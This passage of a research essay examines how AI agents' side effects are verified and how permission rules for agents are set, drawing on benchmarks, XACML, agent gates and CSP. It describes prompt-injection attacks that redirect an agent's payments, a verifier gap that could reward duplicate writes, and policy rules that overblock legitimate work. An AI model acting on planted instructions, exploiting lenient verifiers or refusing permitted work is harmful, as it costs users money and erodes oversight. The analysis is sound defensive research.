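Pysklo and colleagues do not report how many runs did all the requested work and failed only because of a side effect, which is the number of failures that a permissive verifier would have missed. Without documentation for the services, the nine models they tested passed between 29% and 76% of their runs, but these figures combine side effects with unfinished work. Their detailed error analysis sorts mistakes into 31 types, such as choosing the wrong command or stopping too early, but none is an unrequested change to the data. The closest is a failure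 to follow instructions faithfully, which includes adding embellishments. The benchmark therefore shows that a restrictive verifier is practical for a couple of hundred tasks, but not how much difference the restriction makes.

It is also unclear how new the idea is. τ-bench, an older benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, already compares the final database with a goal. According to Pysklo and colleagues, it checks only the part that should have changed. Abrich says it compares the state of the database with a goal state, and suggests this as a general way to check frame conditions. A table comparing several benchmarks lists τ-bench as having partial or indirect checks for side effects. The disagreement is about whether the goal covers the whole database or only the records in the task. In the first case, a deleted dentist appointment makes the two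 states differ and the run fails, while in the second the check misses the deletion.

### Comparing before the change is final

EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison before an agent's changes become permanent, because a company cannot discard its accounts after a bad run the way a benchmark can discard its copy of a database. (These are not the Zhang, Durfee and Singh who wrote about the office robot.) EffectMatch relies on the ability of many databases to hold a group of changes open and then either save or cancel all of them.

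In their example, an agent has approval to change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The application writes this down beforehand as the approved outcome, A. When the agent's command runs, an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification. EffectMatch records everything that changed as the actual outcome, E, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **exact**: the record of changes is complete, and E = A
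- **diverged**: the record is complete, and E ≠ A
- **indeterminate**: nobody can establish that the record is complete

Here E contains a notification that A lacks, so EffectMatch cancels both changes and the invoice stays unpaid. Both A and E include repetitions, so two identical payment requests would count as two.

WorkArena's verifier lacks the third verdict. EffectMatch does not treat missing evidence as a sign that nothing happened, and it blocks any later step that depends on the result. However, it can cancel an unapproved change only where it controls the final save. If an outside service acts immediately, such as by sending a payment, EffectMatch can only detect the unapproved change afterwards and stop the next steps.

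EffectMatch can also compare outcomes at different levels of detail. The coarsest comparison uses only the type of change, the table and the number of writes, which is enough to detect the notification. But if the agent had mistakenly marked invoice 4712 as paid, A and E would both contain one update to the invoice table, and the verdict would be "exact". A finer comparison that includes the individual record and its new value would detect the mistake.

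The researchers tested the system on 206 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task three times unchanged, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated. One alternative saved every result, and another discarded a result if any tool had reported an error. The numbers are out of 618 runs:

| Runs | Save everything | Discard after an error | EffectMatch |
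|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, correct result saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Write left out, wrong result saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Write duplicated, wrong result saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Only 138 of the 618 duplicated writes led to a wrong result. As in AppWorld, repeating an action often changes nothing, and EffectMatch kept those harmless runs, which a ban on repeated calls would have stopped. Discarding runs with an error was worse, because it caught none of the harmful duplicates and threw away 21 correct results in which the agent had recovered from an error.

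The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the approved outcomes for these 206 tasks came from saved results of earlier correct runs. The test shows that EffectMatch can tell an approved result from a different one, but not that anyone could have written the approvals in advance. A smaller test on 12 tasks is more informative on that point, because Zhang and colleagues worked out each approved outcome from the request, the initial data and the business rules before running anything. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong one, including omissions, duplicates, altered values and changes to extra fields.

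### Repeated trials in Thinkingbox

A side effect may also occur in only some of an agent's attempts at the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers shops, travel, car insurance and support for employees of a bank and a consulting firm. The agent changes records while talking to a simulated customer or employee, who often leaves out necessary information until asked.

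Each task has a number of checks, c₁ to cₘ, with a value of 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

V = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₘ

If any check fails, the product is zero. The checks cover the final data and, for 30 tasks, the agent's last message. They should reject wrong, missing and extra effects. For example, when an employee asks to join the remaining courses for new staff, the checks require the right enrolments and reject duplicates. But the formula alone does not make the default restrictive. Unlike in Agent-Diff, whether an unexpected change is rejected depends on the program that extracts each task's effects and on the checks written for that task.

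The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row would have been 0.03%, so the model's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was less predictable, succeeding at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%. Li and colleagues add that many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the data, so neither an error message nor the agent's final reply would have revealed the failure. The headline figures do not separate extra effects from missing ones, which limits the lesson for defaults. Even the strictest grader may miss a side effect that occurs in one run out of ten if it checks only one run of each task.

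### The costs of checking everything

The simplest restrictive verifier would require the final data to exactly match the result of a reference solution. Almost every correct run would fail this check, because databases record when each change happened and give new records arbitrary identification numbers. Someone therefore has to decide which differences the verifier should ignore.

If the list of ignored fields is too short, correct runs fail. WorkArena generates a new serial number each time it sets up a task about computer hardware, and 27 of Abrich's 48 unresolved comparisons failed a consistency check for this reason. A grader with too long a list can miss harmful changes. Suppose a calendar task allows a new event to be any length, so its grader ignores the end times of all events. An agent could then cut every existing meeting to five minutes without failing.

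A narrower exception avoids this. In one of EffectMatch's shopping tests, new items in a cart could have any identification number, but the numbers of existing items had to stay the same. Writing such an exception takes more work than ignoring the field, because the test writer has to think about where the variation comes from.

Tasks with several correct results are harder to grade. In the full version of the astronomy task, the agent has to schedule an event for a time on Saturday evening when Oleksandra is free. If she is free at six and at nine, an assertion that requires six o'clock wrongly rejects nine, while one that allows any time accepts an event that conflicts with her dinner. A benchmark designer can avoid this problem by filling Oleksandra's calendar so that only one time is left, but a company checking real agents has to work with calendars as they are.

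An agent may also need to make intermediate changes that the author did not foresee. For example, it may have to open a conversation before it can send a direct message, and opening the conversation can create a separate record. If no assertion covers that record, a correct run scores zero. Any whitelist is rigid in this way, and the author has to correct the problem one task at a time.

Agent-Diff's score also does not reflect how harmful an unrequested change is. Starting some music and deleting a customer's files both reduce it to zero. If a developer used that score as a training reward, an agent that had permanently deleted one file would lose no more reward by deleting ten. Abrich suggests adding a penalty for side effects to the reward, which could distinguish minor changes from serious ones but would need a weight for each kind of change.

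Writing separate lists for every task takes a lot of work. For Agent-Diff, language models drafted the assertions and the lists of fields to ignore, and people then reviewed the tasks. EffectMatch worked out approved outcomes independently for 15 tasks in all and used saved results for the 206, which gives some idea of the effort. Abrich proposes replacing the assertions for each template with one comparison of the entire final state, but this brings back the problem that a task can have several good results.

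Asking a language model to read the record of each run and look for side effects does not seem reliable so far, though it would be easier. In the AgentHorizon test, which Abrich cites, the best judge for this kind of mistake identified it in only 24.1% of 232 runs with bad side effects.

There is little evidence on how many good runs strict checks reject. Abrich's count checks rejected none of 13 acceptable runs, and EffectMatch rejected none of its 618. But the 13 runs covered only a few tasks, and the 618 had saved results to match, so neither test shows much about how strict checks would grade an agent that solves a task in an unusual way. Existing verifiers already reject some good runs. According to Abrich, Dong and colleagues examined 150 failures from five benchmarks, including WorkArena, and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. A stricter frame condition could add to these errors. In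 a benchmark, however, the only harm is an unfair score, which the author can correct by changing the list and grading the saved run again.

### Whether agents would learn the side effects

Three published methods for training agents, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the three dinner tasks. They calculate rewards from AppWorld's test results. The correct run and the run with a duplicate request both pass all four tests, so all three methods would give them the same reward.

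As Abrich points out, the reward is the same whether or not an agent sends a duplicate. Training would therefore not correct an existing habit of repeating requests, but it would not give an agent a reason to acquire one either. In 29 of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent sent the same request twice, and in six of these the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, at least nine of them on a test that counted requests, and none of the 89 successful runs contained a repetition. These runs came from test tasks rather than the affected training tasks, so they show that agents make this error but not that any agent has benefited from AppWorld's gap.

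Unreliable software could turn this indifference into an incentive to send duplicates. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of getting lost and the agent cannot tell whether it arrived. An agent that sends one request succeeds 90% of the time. If it sends two, at least one arrives 99% of the time, and a verifier that ignores duplicates rewards all of these runs. Training would then favour sending every request twice. If the verifier instead requires exactly one request to arrive, sending two succeeds only when exactly one gets lost, or 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 18% of the time.

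Nobody seems to have tested this. Abrich trained no agent and knows of no comparable study of gaps that concern side effects, but he cites research on other kinds of faulty verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that consistent errors in a verifier can make training stall or collapse, and an anonymous study found that making half of the verifiers too lenient lowered the agents' true ability by 7 points. AppWorld's gap is also consistent, since its tests treat every run of the dinner task alike, but it affects only three of the 90 tasks.

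Li and colleagues trained agents using Thinkingbox's verdict as the reward, and report that the results were competitive with leading models on their benchmark. A verdict meant to reject extra effects can therefore serve as a training reward. Measuring how a lenient verdict affects training would require two agents that differ only in the verifier used to train them. Abrich describes such an experiment, which trains one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, gives each the same amount of computation, and counts duplicate writes during training.

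## Permission rules for software and for language-model agents

A grader that compares databases can reject a bad change only after the agent has made it. In access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what, a guard program checks requests beforehand. When a person or program asks to read a file or send a payment, the guard allows or refuses the request before anything happens. Its lists therefore contain actions and cover their effects only indirectly.

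### Fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for a restrictive default in access control is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to grant access only where a rule permits it. They credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965. Designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and Saltzer and Schroeder consider it safer if nobody can access those objects.

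They also argue that a missing permission is noticed sooner than a missing prohibition, as the example of the robot at the closed door illustrated. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. If the airline keeps a list of permissions and a programmer forgets to let boarding agents print the passenger list, the first boarding agent on shift will complain. If the airline instead keeps a list of prohibitions and the programmer forgets to forbid reservation agents from printing it, nobody complains, because an honest reservation agent has no reason to try. The gap may last until somebody misuses it.

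The claim is that mistakes in whitelists get corrected, even if people make just as many when writing them. This works best for permissions that people use often. If the missing permission is for restoring backups after a disk failure, the staff will discover the omission only when a disk has failed and they need the backups. The argument also doesn't cover entries that are too generous. If the airline lets boarding agents print the list for every flight instead of only their own, the mistake is as easy to miss as a forgotten prohibition.

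Refusal can also do harm, as with the robot and the running tap. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit. People outside cannot use it to enter, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. The door stops people from entering but not from leaving, because locking customers in during a fire would be worse than letting a thief out. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings drawn from experience, not as absolute rules.

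### XACML's four decisions

XACML is a standard language for writing access rules, maintained by the standards body OASIS. According to the *XACML 3.0 core spec*, vendors ship products with maximum privilege to suit as many customers as possible, and most customers then have to restrict them. XACML lets those customers state their default explicitly.

The standard separates the *decision point*, a program that evaluates the rules, from the *enforcement point*, which guards the resource and carries out the decision. Each rule has an effect, Permit or Deny, and may have a target and a condition that limit the requests it covers. The decision point returns one of four answers:

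- **Permit**
- **Deny**
- **NotApplicable**: no rule or policy covers the request
- **Indeterminate**: an error, such as missing data, prevented a decision

NotApplicable corresponds to what lawyers call weak permission, but XACML does not automatically treat it as permission. A *deny-biased* enforcement point refuses a request unless the decision is Permit, while a *permit-biased* one allows it unless the decision is Deny. The standard does not define what a "base" enforcement point does after NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

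An author can also close the gap earlier, in the procedure that combines several rules' answers. *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any rule does and Deny otherwise, while *permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any rule does and Permit otherwise.

Suppose a company has two rules. Rule 1 permits accountants to read invoices, and rule 2 denies contractors any access to invoices. An accountant on the permanent staff now asks to delete an invoice. Rule 1 covers only reading and rule 2 covers only contractors, so neither applies. Deny-unless-permit refuses the request and permit-unless-deny grants it. The first row of the table shows this request, and the others show two harder ones:

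| Request | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A staff accountant deletes an invoice | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |
| An accountant hired as a contractor reads an invoice | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| An accountant deletes an invoice while the staff database is down | NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |

In the second row, deny-unless-permit gives the contractor access because it stops at the first Permit and ignores any Deny. This may surprise a policy writer who chose the procedure because it sounded strict. Deleting Rule 2 would not change any result. For both rules to take effect, the policy needs two layers. The inner layer uses another standard procedure, *deny-overrides*, in which one Deny outweighs any number of Permits and which returns NotApplicable if no rule applies. The outer layer uses deny-unless-permit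 to turn anything other than a Permit into a refusal. Then the contractor cannot read the invoice and the accountant cannot delete it.

Even then, missing data can give someone access they should not have. Suppose the contractor asks to read an invoice while the staff database is down. Unless the author has marked employment status as required, XACML treats the missing status as an empty set of values. Rule 2 doesn't find "contractor" in that set and returns NotApplicable. Rule 1 returns Permit, so the contractor can read the invoice. If the author has marked the status as required, rule 2 returns Indeterminate, the inner layer cannot return Permit, and the outer layer refuses the request. WorkArena's verifier had the same kind of flaw, because it treated a missing warning flag as proof that nothing had changed.

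OASIS recommends denying requests that would otherwise be NotApplicable, but notes that many web servers allow them. A permissive default is safe only if the rules cover every form a request can take. Software often accepts several spellings of the same web address, and a prohibition that covers only one of them leaves the others allowed. Under a restrictive default, a permission that covered only one spelling would lead to a legitimate request being refused, and the user would report it.

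ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) still includes all three kinds of enforcement point, and OASIS's draft *XACML v4.0* still includes the four decisions.

### Allow, ask or deny

Software that runs language-model agents adds the option of asking a person. The model proposes a *tool call*, a request to run a particular function with particular arguments, and the surrounding program decides whether to carry it out. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a system that answers each proposed call with "allow", "prompt" or "deny". It goes through these steps in order and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

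1. Deny the call if a fixed safety check classes it as unsafe.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool without a read-only label.
3. Deny the call if it matches a prohibition for the current run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the user or the host application.
5. Apply the first matching rule of the current mode, such as "workspace-write", which allows controlled file edits and prompts for broad network access.
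6. If nothing has matched, prompt if the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow.

The result of step 6, the closure rule, depends on a label attached to the tool. Suppose no rule mentions either of two tools, one that looks up exchange rates and one that sends text messages. If only the messaging tool is labeled "requires confirmation", the agent looks up rates freely and asks before it sends a message. If whoever registered the messaging tool forgot the label, the agent sends messages without asking.

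As published, the procedure allows a known tool that has no label and no matching rule. Jin and colleagues nevertheless call it conservative and say that unknown tools and ambiguous cases "fail closed". Unknown tools do fail closed, since the agent gets an error message. A developer who wants a restrictive default for known tools as well would have to change the last word of step 6 or add a catch-all rule at the end of step 5.

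The order of the steps also affects the result. Prohibitions for the current run come before the user's rules, so a broad "allow" cannot override them. The ban on changing files in "plan" mode, which is for thinking without side effects, comes after the user's rules, so a standing rule that allows file edits keeps the procedure from reaching the ban. Extensions that check a call before it runs are safer in this respect, because Jin and colleagues describe them only as tightening the result, for instance by turning "allow" into "prompt".

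### Who writes the rules, and what they cost

In Agentao, the rules come from several people. The user picks a mode and answers the prompts, the developer of the host application writes rules, and whoever supplies a tool labels it. A language model can also write rules, either once from a company's policy document or separately for each task.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes the first of these routes. A model reads the policy and proposes rules, a conventional program checks them, and a gate enforces the rules that pass without calling a model. The check turned out to be necessary. From "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Only 10 of the 79 rules proposed for an airline passed, and 5 of the 53 for a shop. Yu and colleagues also replay the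 finished rules over old transcripts to see how often they would have blocked useful work. On a development example, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs.

Progent, a system by another group, takes the second route and has a model write the rules for each request. Yu and colleagues compared the two on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The same model, with 26 billion parameters, acted as the agent throughout and also wrote Progent's rules:

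| Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Written by a model for each task | 62.5% | 52.1% | 5.6% |
| Compiled once from a policy | 70.8% | 67.4% | 0.0% |

Both sets of rules stopped nearly all the attacks, and both seem to have made the agent less useful when there was no attack. With so few tasks, only the 16.7-point loss for the per-task rules is statistically significant. The 8.3-point loss for the compiled rules could be chance, and so could the difference between the two systems. Yu and colleagues, working at a company, built one of the systems they compared. Progent's developers report a much smaller loss with model-written rules, from 79.4% to 76.3%, and a 1.0% attack success rate. The model that wrote the rules in Yu and colleagues' test may be one reason for the gap. CaMeL, which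 redesigns the agent to track where data came from, lost between 3 and 32 points depending on the model.

A single task explains much of the trade-off. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. Rules written from the request cannot name the account, so Progent allowed any payee, and some payments went to the attacker. The compiled rule permits payments only to payees whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. It stopped every payment to the attacker but also blocked payment of the real bill, because the payee was new. An approval prompt could have let the real payment through if the user had recognised the account number.

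Restrictions can also help an agent finish its work. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, 66.3% of the unrestricted agent's changes to airline data broke the policy, and the compiled rules reduced this to 2.6%. The agent's success rate also rose significantly when a task counted only if the agent completed it in all of its two, three or four attempts. This is probably because the benchmark grades the final data, so a forbidden change can fail a run. If the gate blocks the change, the agent may still complete the task correctly. By contrast, in AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, restrictions mostly blocked useful actions.

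### Approval by habit

When a system asks the user about calls its rules don't cover, the protection is only as good as the user's answer. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, an interface should let people apply protection correctly "routinely and automatically". That is a sensible aim for protecting files, but a permission prompt is meant to make someone think about a particular call, so a user who approves it automatically defeats its purpose.

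Users have good reasons to stop reading approval requests. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and reading each one properly takes 10 seconds. A user who approves everything saves over eight minutes a day and is right 99.9% of the time. She also approves one harmful request every 20 working days on average, and may never connect the damage with her approval. Fail-safe defaults were meant to avoid this kind of unnoticed mistake.

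Careless rules make the problem worse by requiring approval for calls that could do no harm. One of Yu and colleagues' early compilations applied a requirement to confirm changes with the customer to eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. The obvious remedy is to ask fewer, better-chosen questions, and Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot chose its questions with that aim.

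A user can also stop the prompts by granting a standing permission. In Agentao, a user's rule decides the request at step 4, before step 6 can prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of shortcut, telling designers to be sceptical of remembering the result of an earlier check because circumstances may have changed. If the standing rule names only the tool, permission to delete one temporary folder also covers a later request to delete something else.

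Even when a user is paying attention, it may be unclear what their yes covers. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires confirmation before a change. The unrestricted agent's violation rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover a batch of changes. Nearly half of its apparent violations therefore depend on how much a single yes permits, the same question that arose about permission to eat a cookie.

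The argument about habit rests on incentives and a principle drawn from experience. It does not show how often people approve a harmful call. Researchers could test this directly by hiding a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many users approve them.

### How whitelists become too broad

Developers, like users, are tempted to widen a list because that is often the quickest way to stop it from blocking something they need. There are good counts of the result for Content Security Policy, a mechanism by which a website sets which scripts the browser may run and where they may come from. It is meant to limit the damage if an attacker inserts a script into a page.

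Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, collected the policies of about 1.7 million hosts from Google's search index. After removing duplicates they had 26,011 policies, of which 22,425 were in force and tried to restrict scripts. They found these faults, and many policies had more than one:

| Fault | Share of the 22,425 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits any script written directly into the page | 87.63% |
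| Lists a host that also serves unsafe material | 79.17% |
| Permits scripts from any host | 21.48% |
| Omits browser plug-ins, which can also run scripts | 9.40% |
| Gives no effective protection | 94.68% |

The most common fault probably arises because complying takes so much work. Many websites have scripts scattered through their pages, and their owners would have to rewrite large parts of the site to move them. Owners can instead permit all these scripts with a single keyword, but it also permits any script an attacker inserts. The site keeps working, so the fault is easy to miss.

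For plug-ins, the rule for omitted items depends on the level of the list. If the policy lists a category, such as scripts, the browser blocks every source not listed for it. But if the policy omits a whole category and sets no general fallback, the browser allows everything in it. An author who thinks of the policy as a whitelist can therefore leave a category open by forgetting it.

Weichselbaum and colleagues then looked at the 2,437 strictest policies, which had none of the obvious loopholes, such as permission for any host. Just over half of these still gave no protection, mostly because they trusted a host that served something unsafe. Fourteen of the 15 most commonly listed hosts served such material, which was often harmless until another site's policy trusted the host.

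Long lists were much worse than short ones. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and at that length 94.8% of policies failed. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If each host independently has a probability q of being unsafe, a list of n hosts contains at least one unsafe host with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each host had a 20% chance of being unsafe (a made-up figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe host would be 20% for a list of one, 49% for three and 93% for 12. Hosts on real lists are not independent, because many sites trust the same few popular ones, but the risk still rises with each addition because every entry has to be safe for the list to work.

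The study is a snapshot from 2016, so it shows that the lists were too broad but not that they had grown. Some may have been broad from the start, and Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that others belonged to sites still adapting to the mechanism. They conclude that site owners should stop listing hosts and instead mark each trusted script with a secret token that changes every time the page loads. This keeps the restrictive default but makes the entries much narrower, since the owner approves individual scripts instead of everything a host might serve.

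### Harmful uses of permitted actions

Even a narrow entry can cover both harmless and harmful uses of one action, as "push" did for the robot with the box. Agentao's rules can depend on a call's arguments, so a developer who lets the agent run commands can still set different rules for listing files and deleting them. But the same command to delete a folder may be routine cleaning in one case and destroy a week's work in another.

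In the banking test, the compiled rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the planted instructions led the agent to send money to a payee already in the user's account history. The policy permits payments to known payees, so the gate allowed these. AgentDojo did not count these runs as successful attacks, because the attacker received nothing, but the user lost money to someone she had not meant to pay. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs.

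A stricter entry could permit payments only to payees named in the current request, but it would also block "pay the bill, like last month", which relies on the history to identify the payee. A check on the resulting state would detect the extra payment, but perhaps only after the money had left the account.
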